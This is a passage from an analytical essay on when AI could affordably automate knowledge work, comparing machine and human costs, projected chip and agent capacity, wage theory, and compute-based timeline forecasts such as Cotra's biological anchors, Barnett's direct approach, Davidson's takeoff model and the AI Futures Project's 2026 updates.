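Better chips explain little of the change. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, an improvement of around 50 percent a year. That is faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, but it means only about a threefold gain since their essay. Most of the gap closed because AI can do this work with far less than 10^20 FLOP/s. They had said that if AI became cheap enough by 2043, a lower compute requirement would almost certainly be the reason.

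Current agents belong in the lowest of the paper's ten bands. If all AI work belongs there, the 
cost step's probability rises from 16 percent to 98 percent under the paper's forecast for chips. The overall probability then rises from 0.4 percent to about 2.5 percent. It stays low because the probabilities of the other nine steps, which include cheap robots and no war over Taiwan, multiply to a small number.

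When AI can't do a kind of work, there is no machine price to compare with the human one. METR (2026) defines the cost of a given level of performance as the smallest expenditure that gets a model to a target score, so the cost is finite only if the model can reach that score. None of the models that Epoch AI tested met its standard for an employee, so an hour of such an employee's work has no machine price yet.

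### Erdil's fleet calculation

A low running cost is of limited use if there are too few chips. Erdil checked his forecast of full remote-work automation around 2045 by estimating how much computing the world could afford by then:

3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × $10 trillion a year ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds a year ≈ 10^26 FLOP/s

An H100 at $2 an hour provides about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so the first number implies a 170-fold improvement in 20 years, or about 29 percent a year. Erdil calls $10 trillion a year generous. The world spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's chips in 2024 and now spends about four times as much a year.

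At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the world's roughly eight billion brains total a little under 10^25 FLOP/s, a tenth of the fleet's. Erdil doesn't know whether AI will be more or less efficient than the brain, so he treats this point as a sensible default for when AI's work becomes more economically important than people's.

His calculation sets a higher bar than remote work requires. It includes a tenfold margin, without which the same spending and yearly improvement would match all human brains by about 2036. It also counts the brains of children, retired people and everyone who works with their hands. Milkweed puts the number of knowledge workers at roughly a billion. Matching their hours would take about 230 million H100s running around the clock, or 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP/s.

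The world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has been slower lately. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table extends both rates from December 2026.

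| Target | Capacity needed | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion knowledge workers | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP/s | Mid-2029 | End of 2028 |
| All human brains | 10^25 FLOP/s | Late 2033 | Early 2032 |
| Erdil's fleet | 10^26 FLOP/s | Early 2036 | Early 2034 |

The dates in the lower rows are probably too early. If chips improve by 30 to 50 percent a year, capacity can grow 2.5-fold a year only if spending nearly doubles annually. Spending would then pass $10 trillion a year in the early 2030s, and after that most growth would have to come from better chips. This limit affects the top row less, but its date depends on every chip doing office work. If only a fifth of them do, the date is one to two years later.

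Buildings and power add to the cost of the chips. Epoch AI lists a data center built for Anthropic and Amazon that has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, cost $35 billion and draws 1.1 gigawatts. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $30,000 for the chip alone. At the same rates, a fleet for a billion knowledge workers would cost around $11.5 trillion and draw 360 gigawatts. Newer chips should reduce both the cost and the power draw.

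### Does AI need as much computing as a person?

What Erdil's assumption of brain-level computing implies depends on the estimate of the brain, as the table shows for H100s at $2 an hour.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour | People that 20 million H100s could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 10^15 | $2 | 20 million |
| Restrepo | 10^16 to 10^18 | $20 to $2,000 | 20,000 to 2 million |
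| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | $200,000 to $2 million | 20 to 200 |

Erdil's main argument rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people do without effort are often the hardest to automate. Evolution has had a long time to make the brain efficient at seeing, moving and dealing with other people, but no time to make it good at long division. He estimates that computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the kind of research OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. If the trend continues, AI will have its smallest advantage in the last jobs it learns to do.

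He also notes that an H100 brings in about $10,000 a year in revenue, which is close to the world's economic output per person. This suggests that a chip was no more productive in 2025 than a typical person. He expected revenue per chip to stay flat or fall until AI had automated much of the economy. So far he has been roughly right. Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn about $6,500 a year for each of the world's H100-equivalents, not counting other companies' sales.

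AI may well need less computation than a human brain for the same work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a call center worker has to run a visual cortex, a sense of smell and athletic reflexes all day, while an AI doing the job could leave them out. A computer can also do sums with a few thousand transistors instead of billions of neurons. Erdil accepts that companies will use scarce chips to replace the most productive workers first, which makes each chip worth more than an average brain. He expects this advantage to matter more once AI has automated most of the economy.

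Measurements of working agents are surprisingly close to Erdil's guess. Milkweed estimates that, on tasks models can do, an H100 does an hour of expert work in about half an hour. That figure assumes Amazon's price of roughly $12 per chip-hour, and at $2 the same money would rent three hours. A rough calculation for 2027 gives a similar answer. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold over the next year, it will reach about 55 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects chips shipped by then to run 30 million to 170 million frontier agents at once, so each agent would use between a third of an H100 and two H100s.

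The match may be partly luck, because agents rarely use a chip's full arithmetic speed and nobody knows the brain's equivalent speed. It also holds only for the best current models, since an efficient open model needs about a thirtieth of an H100 per agent. Erdil's assumption therefore works well for estimating what the newest abilities cost when they arrive, but not what they will cost two years later.

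### How many agents the chips could run

The number of AI agents affects growth as well as jobs. In an October 2025 essay, Epoch AI explains that an economy can double its number of AI chips every year, but not its population. If AI could fully substitute for people, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does now.

Jason Li's October 2026 estimate starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of very fast memory that AI processors need. This supply limits how many processors companies can make. Li took projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300 processors they would support, and multiplied by the number of agents each processor can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

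The number of agents depends mostly on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates 30 million to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up to 170 million for other frontier models, and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 full-time employees. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) therefore equates the frontier agents with 140 million to 700 million full-time workers and the DeepSeek agents with 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

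This estimate counts hours of work, but their quality varies. An agent may write a program in ten minutes that would take a person all day, then spend the rest of the day failing at a task a new hire could do. The estimate also includes all the hardware that the memory supply would allow, although builders may not finish the data centers on time and AI companies need many of the chips for research.

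Li and Bye also estimate that the agents' work would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if only 20 percent of the computing served paying customers at the prices AI companies now charge software developers. Divided among the Claude Fable 5 agents, that is about $50 per agent-hour, twice Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's threshold. This is a selling price, though, and companies could charge less. If DeepSeek's agents cost the same per chip, an hour of their work would cost between $0.80 and $1.60.

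AI companies' revenue will probably fall short of those trillions. Li and Bye expect the leading developers to reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if revenue keeps growing fivefold annually. That would be only $10 to $19 per agent-hour. Unless demand grows faster, companies will have to cut prices or leave chips without paying work. A glut of chips would hurt investors but make it cheaper to replace workers with AI.

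### The falling price of a given ability

Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent a quarter over the past three years. At that rate, the cost falls to about a thirteenth in a year. The costs of DNA sequencing and lithium batteries, two famous cases of falling costs, fell much more slowly.

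Other measurements also show prices falling, but at different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and software engineering, and finds that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Chips that improve by 50 percent a year would bring the total to 4.5-fold, and competition and other market forces would account for the rest. A broader summary from Epoch AI puts the fall at 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance chosen. That range is so wide that a forecaster can get almost any date by picking a convenient test, so the averages are safer.

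Milkweed used a tenfold yearly fall to predict that the available chips could do 1 percent of the world's knowledge work in 2025, 10 percent in 2026 and 100 percent in 2027, assuming models were capable of it. By Li's count, the chips shipped through 2027 could run frontier agents for enough hours to cover the work of 14 to 70 percent of a billion knowledge workers. Milkweed's 2027 prediction was therefore somewhat too optimistic for frontier models, but DeepSeek's agents could cover all of the work several times over.

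The price of the best available model need not fall. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the progress on advanced tests came from models that cost more to run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending on inference. Epoch AI expects a chip shortage to raise the price of frontier models for customers willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models that it thinks will soon match today's frontier.

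### New tasks start out expensive

Erdil and the philosopher Toby Ord both object that if the remaining jobs are the hardest ones, AI might learn to do them and still cost more than people. Models learn harder tasks partly by working longer on them, and they use computing at every step as they write out long chains of reasoning, call other programs and check the results. The usual answer to this objection is that prices are falling.

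In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that newly possible tasks often require more steps and are expensive at first, but argues that the cost of any fixed ability then falls quickly. The table shows how long AI would take to match a person's price after it can first do a task.

| Starting price | If cost falls 5-fold a year | If cost falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a person's | 1.4 years | 11 months |
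| 100 times | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |

On these figures, high starting prices delay automation by a few years at most if the price trend continues. It might not, since the data come mainly from tests with clear answers, and few office jobs resemble such tests.

The relevant price is the cost per completed task, which includes failures and the time people spend checking:

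cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a job takes a person eight hours at $40 an hour, or $320. An AI attempt costs $50, checking it takes a reviewer half an hour, or $20, and half the attempts succeed. A completed job then takes two attempts on average and costs $140. If the price of computing falls tenfold, the cost drops to $50, of which $40 is the reviewer's pay and would remain even if computing were free. After a year or two of falling prices, the cost of using AI for such work depends mainly on how often it succeeds and how easily people can tell whether it has.

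METR's measure of expenditure at a fixed score captures the first of these, because a model that often fails has to spend more to reach the same score. It doesn't include the cost of the reviewer. The 2026 price data are therefore a good answer to the objection about computing, but they provide little evidence about work that is slow to check, such as a legal strategy or a plan for a new product.

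### Where wages settle

Wages will change as machines take over more work, which a comparison of AI's cost with today's wage ignores. Restrepo models how wages change through to the end of this process. The model distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which isn't. Bottlenecks probably include producing energy and moving goods, while live performance and crafts are probably supplementary.

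Restrepo proves that if computing can do every kind of work and keeps growing, it eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. The wage for a job that both people and machines do then settles at

wage = rent for a unit of computing × units of computing needed to do the same work

Employers can hire a person or rent the chips, and they won't pay more for one than for the other. People may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work, but they earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If they earned more, employers would automate that work too.

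Pay need not fall to $2 an hour just because an H100 rents for $2. If one H100 could do work worth $40 an hour, companies would bid up the rent until there were far more chips. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could always produce what they did before without using AI. Some workers can still lose. Total wages could also fall if people had to compete with the AI economy for something else scarce that they need, such as land.

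Labor's share of income shrinks toward zero because output keeps growing with computing while wages level off. The share can't exceed the computing needed to replicate all human work, divided by that amount plus the machines' own computing. With Erdil's figures of 10^25 FLOP/s to replicate human work and 10^26 for the machines, workers would receive at most 9 percent of income, compared with about 60 percent in the United States now.

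The theorem depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that enough computing can replace any worker, including a plumber or a therapist. Restrepo allows for such jobs by letting them require very large amounts of computing, plus energy and machines. The second is that computing grows without limit. Restrepo assumes this growth rather than deriving it from the cost of making chips. The third is that markets are competitive, so that workers and chips each earn what they add to output. If a few companies controlled most of the chips, wages could differ from what the theorem predicts.

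How suddenly wages change depends on whether chips or AI abilities are in short supply. When AI can do a job but chips are scarce, employers automate gradually and pay changes smoothly. When chips are plentiful but AI lacks a necessary ability, pay can stay high until someone finds a way to provide it. Pay then drops suddenly for workers who have no other tasks to move to. The evidence from 2026 fits the second case better for most office jobs, because companies are buying chips for tens of millions of agents before any model can do a whole job to an employer's standard. The longer this continues, the more chips will be available to run the first model that meets that standard.

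## Estimates from the computing needed for training

Companies may soon own enough chips to run a very large machine workforce, but wages, revenue and chip counts don't show when anyone will have a model good enough to do the work. Some forecasters therefore estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model and when a developer could afford it.

### Why forecasters count computing

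Forecasters can count the compute used to train a model and convert it into dollars using the rental price of the chips. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the best-known forecast of this kind, argues for focusing on compute partly because algorithms and data have no standard units.

AI systems have also become more capable as training compute has grown. Researchers invented many of the methods behind modern AI decades ago, but these methods beat their rivals only once people had enough computing to use them at scale. According to Epoch AI, training compute grew ten-billionfold between 2010 and 2022, while the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms grew only 44-fold over much of the same period. Experiments have also produced scaling laws, formulas that predict how well a model will do at its training task from its size and the amount of training data. In *What Happened With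 Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander reviews six years of such forecasting and finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that progress since 2020 came from building giant data centers.

Forecasters can also measure compute before there is a product to sell, which they can't do with revenue. The weak point is that they have to infer how much compute a transformative model would need, because nobody has trained one. They base their estimates on things such as the brain, human writing or the progress of existing models.

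### From a requirement to a price and a date

Once a forecaster has a requirement, the price follows from simple division:

cost in year t = R ÷ (A × P)

R is the FLOP it would take to train the model with the algorithms of some base year. A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since then, and P is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys in year t. The model becomes affordable when this cost falls below W, the most that any developer will spend on one training run. If A, P and W all grow at steady rates, the wait is

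years = ln(cost today ÷ W today) ÷ ln(yearly growth of A × P × W)

Suppose the run costs 10,000 times too much today. It becomes affordable after four years if the product of A, P and W grows tenfold a year, and after more than 13 years if the product doubles each year.

This is the cost of the final training run alone, so a developer that can only just afford it can't afford the whole project.

### Cotra's biological anchors

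Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, based her estimate of the computing needed for training on the human brain, which is proof that some amount of computing can produce general intelligence. The estimate is for a single model that, running as many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six answers, which she called anchors.

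Three of the anchors describe neural networks about as powerful as a brain. Cotra estimated that the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed that a model would need ten times as much, because the software of 2020 was probably less efficient than what evolution had produced. Neural networks usually do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter (or weight) for each input they process. She expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, which fits how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. A network running at 10^16 FLOP/s would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

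Larger models need more training examples. Cotra estimated the total with the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × N^α

where F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, N is its number of parameters, and K and α are constants from experiments, with α around 0.8. K × N^α is the number of training examples, which comes to about 10^13. H is the effective horizon length, the seconds of experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Multiplying 10^16 by 10^13 gives 10^29 FLOP for each second of horizon. Cotra's own results are closer to 10^30, probably because she combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying central values.

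The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a research project might get useful feedback only after months. She thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible. Long horizons might be necessary for abilities such as learning new skills quickly, because natural selection shaped those abilities over generations lasting years. Developers might avoid long horizons by breaking long tasks into short ones or having people judge intermediate steps, or skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. She made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

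The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but sets the model's parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, only about 750 million. With fewer parameters, the model needs fewer training examples, though each example lasts for years.

The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does by age 32, which is 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had trained on about as much text as a person could take in over 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play.

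The evolution anchor counts the computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 were alive at any time. At 10^4 FLOP/s each, they would have done 10^41 FLOP in total over 10^16 seconds.

The table combines Epoch AI's summary of the median requirements with Cotra's weights. Each weight is her probability that the anchor gives the smallest amount of computing that would work.

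| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning somewhat less efficient than a child's | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, few parameters, feedback over years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
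| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all animal brains have done | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

She also ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. She reasoned that if so little computing were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model or at least made a lot of money trying. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability.

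In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that her estimate of the computing needed to train transformative AI still spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

To get a date, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. She based that ceiling on past government megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Under these assumptions, a transformative model had about an 8 percent chance of becoming affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

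Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that if computing kept getting cheaper at roughly the rates Cotra assumed, developers would probably be able to afford even some of the most extreme requirements within the century. This argument doesn't depend on the exact weights given to the anchors. On this view, the anchors are more useful for identifying plausible decades than for picking a year.

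### What went wrong with the 2050 date

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, and later data would make it earlier still. According to Astral Codex Ten, she was close on both spending and chip prices. Her figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI later measured at threefold. She had taken her rate mainly from one study of image recognition and lowered it. She warned readers that she had researched this part of the forecast least.

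This counts against the estimated date but supports the method fairly well, since correcting a few growth rates brings the answer close to what many forecasters now expect. Alexander adds that the choice of anchors made little difference, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Using the medium horizon alone hardly changes the date.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that estimating the computing requirement is the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It is too early to say that about most of Cotra's range, because nobody will know the requirement until somebody has trained a transformative model. But the lifetime anchor's estimate of 10^28, at the low end, was too low. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and six years of 10.7-fold annual growth would put today's leading models near 5 × 10^29 effective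 FLOP, yet they aren't transformative.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected the whole approach because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. No such AI has appeared, but he was right that the date was too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that such an elaborate model depended on just one or two numbers. He mainly meant the price of computing and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside, though it turned out to be the number that mattered.

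The formula for training data has changed as well. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance between size and data, then tested the result on a model called Chinchilla. It found that data should grow in proportion to a model's size, so α should be 1 instead of 0.8. Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 post, drew opposite conclusions from this finding.

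One reader pointed out that Cotra's median model already needed 22 trillion data points, while the public text suitable for training came to about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Chinchilla rule, which calls for roughly 20 tokens per parameter, would raise her figure to 6,000 trillion. Another reader thought the rule made a brain-sized model unnecessary. Animals can't easily get more experience, so evolution may have compensated by giving them larger brains, but a developer could train a smaller model on more data. Today's agents are weak evidence for this, since the best run on a fifth or less of the 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra assumed, though none is transformative.

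### The direct approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses scaling laws, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much training a language model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a person's. If a model can write a scientific paper that a trained judge can't distinguish from a scientist's, it can presumably do the thinking behind the paper. The essay *Now this is forecasting* identifies this inference as the crucial assumption. Epoch AI chose science as the task because it thought software alone would most likely transform the economy by automating research.

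The Chinchilla scaling law has the form

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants from experiments, different from those in the earlier formulas. L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. E is the part that no amount of training can remove, because human writing is never fully predictable. As Barnett explains in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, getting all the way down to E would take infinite computing, so human-level writing has to correspond to a loss slightly above it.

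The size of that margin depends on the length of the text. Every token gives a judge a little evidence about who wrote it, and the average amount for an ideal judge is L − E. The longest text that can fool a judge is therefore roughly

length in tokens = s × ln(odds the judge requires) ÷ (L − E)

where s allows for people being slower than an ideal judge at noticing evidence. Suppose L − E is 0.01 and the judge wants odds of ten to one before calling the text a fake. An ideal judge needs 230 tokens. A human judge who is 50 times slower needs 11,500, about the length of a long article.

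With DeepMind's exponents, about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, training a model to fake a text twice as long takes roughly 90 times as much computing. A forecaster who requires convincing books instead of convincing papers therefore adds several orders of magnitude to the training compute estimate. Barnett's central range for transformative AI was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10^40 a reasonable hard upper bound.

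Even the central range may be too high, because a model can do a job well without doing it the way a person would. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound on the computing needed, conditional on scaling laws holding far beyond the range in which anyone has tested them. Barnett agrees that it is an upper bound and doesn't expect developers to build transformative AI by training it to copy people exactly. Reinforcement learning strengthens this argument, since it rewards a model for getting the right answer rather than for sounding human.

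Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates dates by combining the computing requirement with forecasts for investment, hardware prices and algorithms. The dates are sensitive to how slow human judges are and how long the text has to be. Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the published Chinchilla formula, and correcting them made the dates earlier.

### Davidson's gap between some work and all work

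Cotra's forecast treats transformative AI as arriving all at once, when the first sufficiently large training run becomes affordable. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which AI takes over work gradually. He set the requirement for full automation at about 10^36 FLOP and asked how much less computing it would take to automate part of the work. In his central estimate, going from 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent would take two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20 percent to 100 percent would take another four. He based the gap on seven considerations, including how AI models' abilities change with model size and how animals' behavior changes with brain size.

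The gap matters because partial automation speeds up further automation. AI that does a fifth of all tasks attracts investment and helps researchers design chips and algorithms. Effective compute then grows faster, AI automates more tasks, and research speeds up again. In the original version, effective compute initially grew about 2.5-fold a year, which would take ten years to add four orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that, with the feedback, Davidson expected AI to cross the gap in about three years and become clearly superhuman less than a year later. He expected full automation around 2040.

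In *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox (2025) raised the model's growth in effective compute to about 12-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's data, and replaced the original requirement with one based on what AI could already do. He estimated that the best models of late 2024 had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP to train and could do roughly 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. He applied Davidson's gap to that starting point and got 2 × 10^32 FLOP for full automation, nearly four orders of magnitude below the original figure.

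| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original, 2023 | Around 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox predicts full automation in 2026 under his aggressive scenario and in 2035 under his conservative one, with an average of 2030. The year 2026 is almost over, and full automation has not happened.

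The 2.5 percent figure is a guess. Crox based it on METR's tests of AI agents and on interviews with researchers, but neither measures the share of research tasks that AI can do. His result doesn't depend much on the figure, because even if models could do only 1 percent of the tasks in 2024, the requirement would rise to about 5 × 10^32, which adds less than five months at 12-fold growth. An error in the size of Davidson's gap would matter more, because every extra order of magnitude adds about a year. Skill at AI research, which is mostly software, may also be a poor guide to how soon AI can do the rest of the economy's work.

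Crox expected the training runs of 2027 to use data centers costing about $10 billion, which large companies could easily afford. Replying to a reader, he accepted that the data centers would probably cost more and that a company's total computing bill would be much higher than the cost of the training run.

### A worked example

The formula for training cost gives very different bills for requirements that forecasters have taken seriously. Take a requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which lies between the medians for Cotra's medium and long horizons. Suppose algorithms became six times as efficient every year for six years. The total gain is 6^6, or about 47,000, so in 2026 the run needs

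10^36.5 ÷ 46,656 ≈ 6.8 × 10^31 FLOP

Suppose also that a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, about what an H100 manages at 40 percent utilization, and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ÷ 2 = 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP

and the bill is about $94 trillion. That is close to the world's yearly output, nearly five times Erdil's estimate of yearly pay for remote work, and about eight times the cost of a fleet of chips to match a billion knowledge workers. People often assume that compute-based estimates make transformative AI look cheap and labor-based ones make it look expensive. With a requirement this high, it is the other way around.

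If algorithms improved only threefold a year, the total gain would be 729-fold and the training run would cost about $6,000 trillion, 64 times as much as with sixfold annual gains. With sixfold gains and a lower requirement of 10^32 FLOP, the median for Cotra's short horizon, the run would cost $3 billion.

The table adds two more of Cotra's medians and shows when each run would become affordable, assuming that a developer will spend $1 billion on a single run today. The calculation also uses Crox's figures, in which spending grows 2.5-fold a year and chips deliver 40 percent more computing per dollar each year.

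| Requirement, 2020 algorithms | Cost in 2026, sixfold gains | Affordable | Cost in 2026, threefold gains | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36.5 | $94 trillion | Autumn 2030 | $6,000 trillion | Mid-2033 |
| 3 × 10^34 | $890 billion | Early 2029 | $57 trillion | Mid-2031 |
| 10^32 | $3 billion | Spring 2027 | $190 billion | Early 2029 |
| 10^28 | $300,000 | Already | $19 million | Already |

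A run that costs $94 trillion today could be affordable in four years, because A, P and W are all growing and their product rises 21-fold a year. The dates in the top three rows are only about four years apart, even though the requirements differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

The latest dates are probably too early. By mid-2033, a single training run would cost about $440 billion, which is above Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Crox doubts that spending can keep growing at its present pace much beyond 2030 unless AI already looks very close to full automation.

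### Setting the requirement from the length of tasks

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate from measurements of AI models' abilities, which were a better basis than the brain. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks the model completes 50% of the time. Cotra's horizon is different and describes how long feedback takes during training. The AI Futures Project used METR's results for coding tasks in a forecasting model it released in December 2025.

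The model's first milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. This is much less demanding than doing most of the world's work, but the group expects such AI to speed up the research that leads to broader abilities. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need, then extends the trend relating time horizon to effective compute to estimate how much effective compute that requires. The model then simulates how quickly developers will reach that amount, accounting for the help they get from AI.

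Suppose the best models can do 20-hour tasks and an automated coder needs to handle 1,280-hour tasks, about eight months of full-time work. Task length would then have to double six times. If each doubling requires three times as much effective compute, the automated coder needs 3^6, or 729, times the present level. But the doublings may get easier, since a model that can plan for a month may have little left to learn to plan for two. If each doubling takes 15 percent fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before, the requirement falls to about 96 times the present level.

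The data so far don't establish how quickly the doublings get easier, and changing this one assumption can move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, calls this a huge weakness and lists another, which is that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

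That update therefore adds two more ways to set the requirement. The group's favorite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts uplift at 2 today, its doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19:

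log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from the summer of 2026, this gives the spring of 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks its figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An uplift of 4 that doubles every 3.5 months, the rate the group derives from Anthropic's surveys, gives a date of mid-2027. An uplift of 1.04 that doubles every five months, the rate Kokotajlo uses, gives the spring of 2030. This range is wide for such a near date, but much narrower than the range from time horizons.

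The other new method uses the leading company's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. The index has been rising about 15 points a year. Forecasters guess how much the leading company would earn when it first has an automated coder, then convert that revenue into index points and the points into effective compute. A revenue forecast made this way can allow for a slowdown in data-center construction, which a simple extrapolation over time can't. The method also combines the labor-based and compute-based approaches.

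All three methods gave Kokotajlo basically the same date. He chose the inputs before seeing the results, and the agreement makes him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he made all the guesses, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that he and his colleagues may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. Their forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

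The group's dates have moved both later and earlier. Its April 2025 model put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028. The December model moved it to about 2032, mostly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's contribution to research and only partly because of new evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after METR improved its tests and evaluated newer models. The summer update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. Changes to the model's design have therefore moved the forecast by years, at least as much as AI progress over the same period has.

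Requirements set this way imply much lower costs than the biological anchors do. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it will be 63 times its present level in 21 months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would contribute about a factor of seven, and training runs would have to grow about ninefold to make up the rest. If the largest run today costs $1 billion, the one that produces an automated coder would cost about $9 billion at today's chip prices.

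That sum still assumes that training compute largely determines what a model can do, and the AI Futures Project has become less sure of this. Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines ability "increasingly fraught." Effective compute is meaningful only if there is a way to tell when two models are equally capable, so a forecaster needs a test of ability in any case. Stating the requirement in index points avoids this problem, but the forecaster must then estimate how many points a dollar of training will buy in order to put a price on it.

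## How far better algorithms cut the training bill

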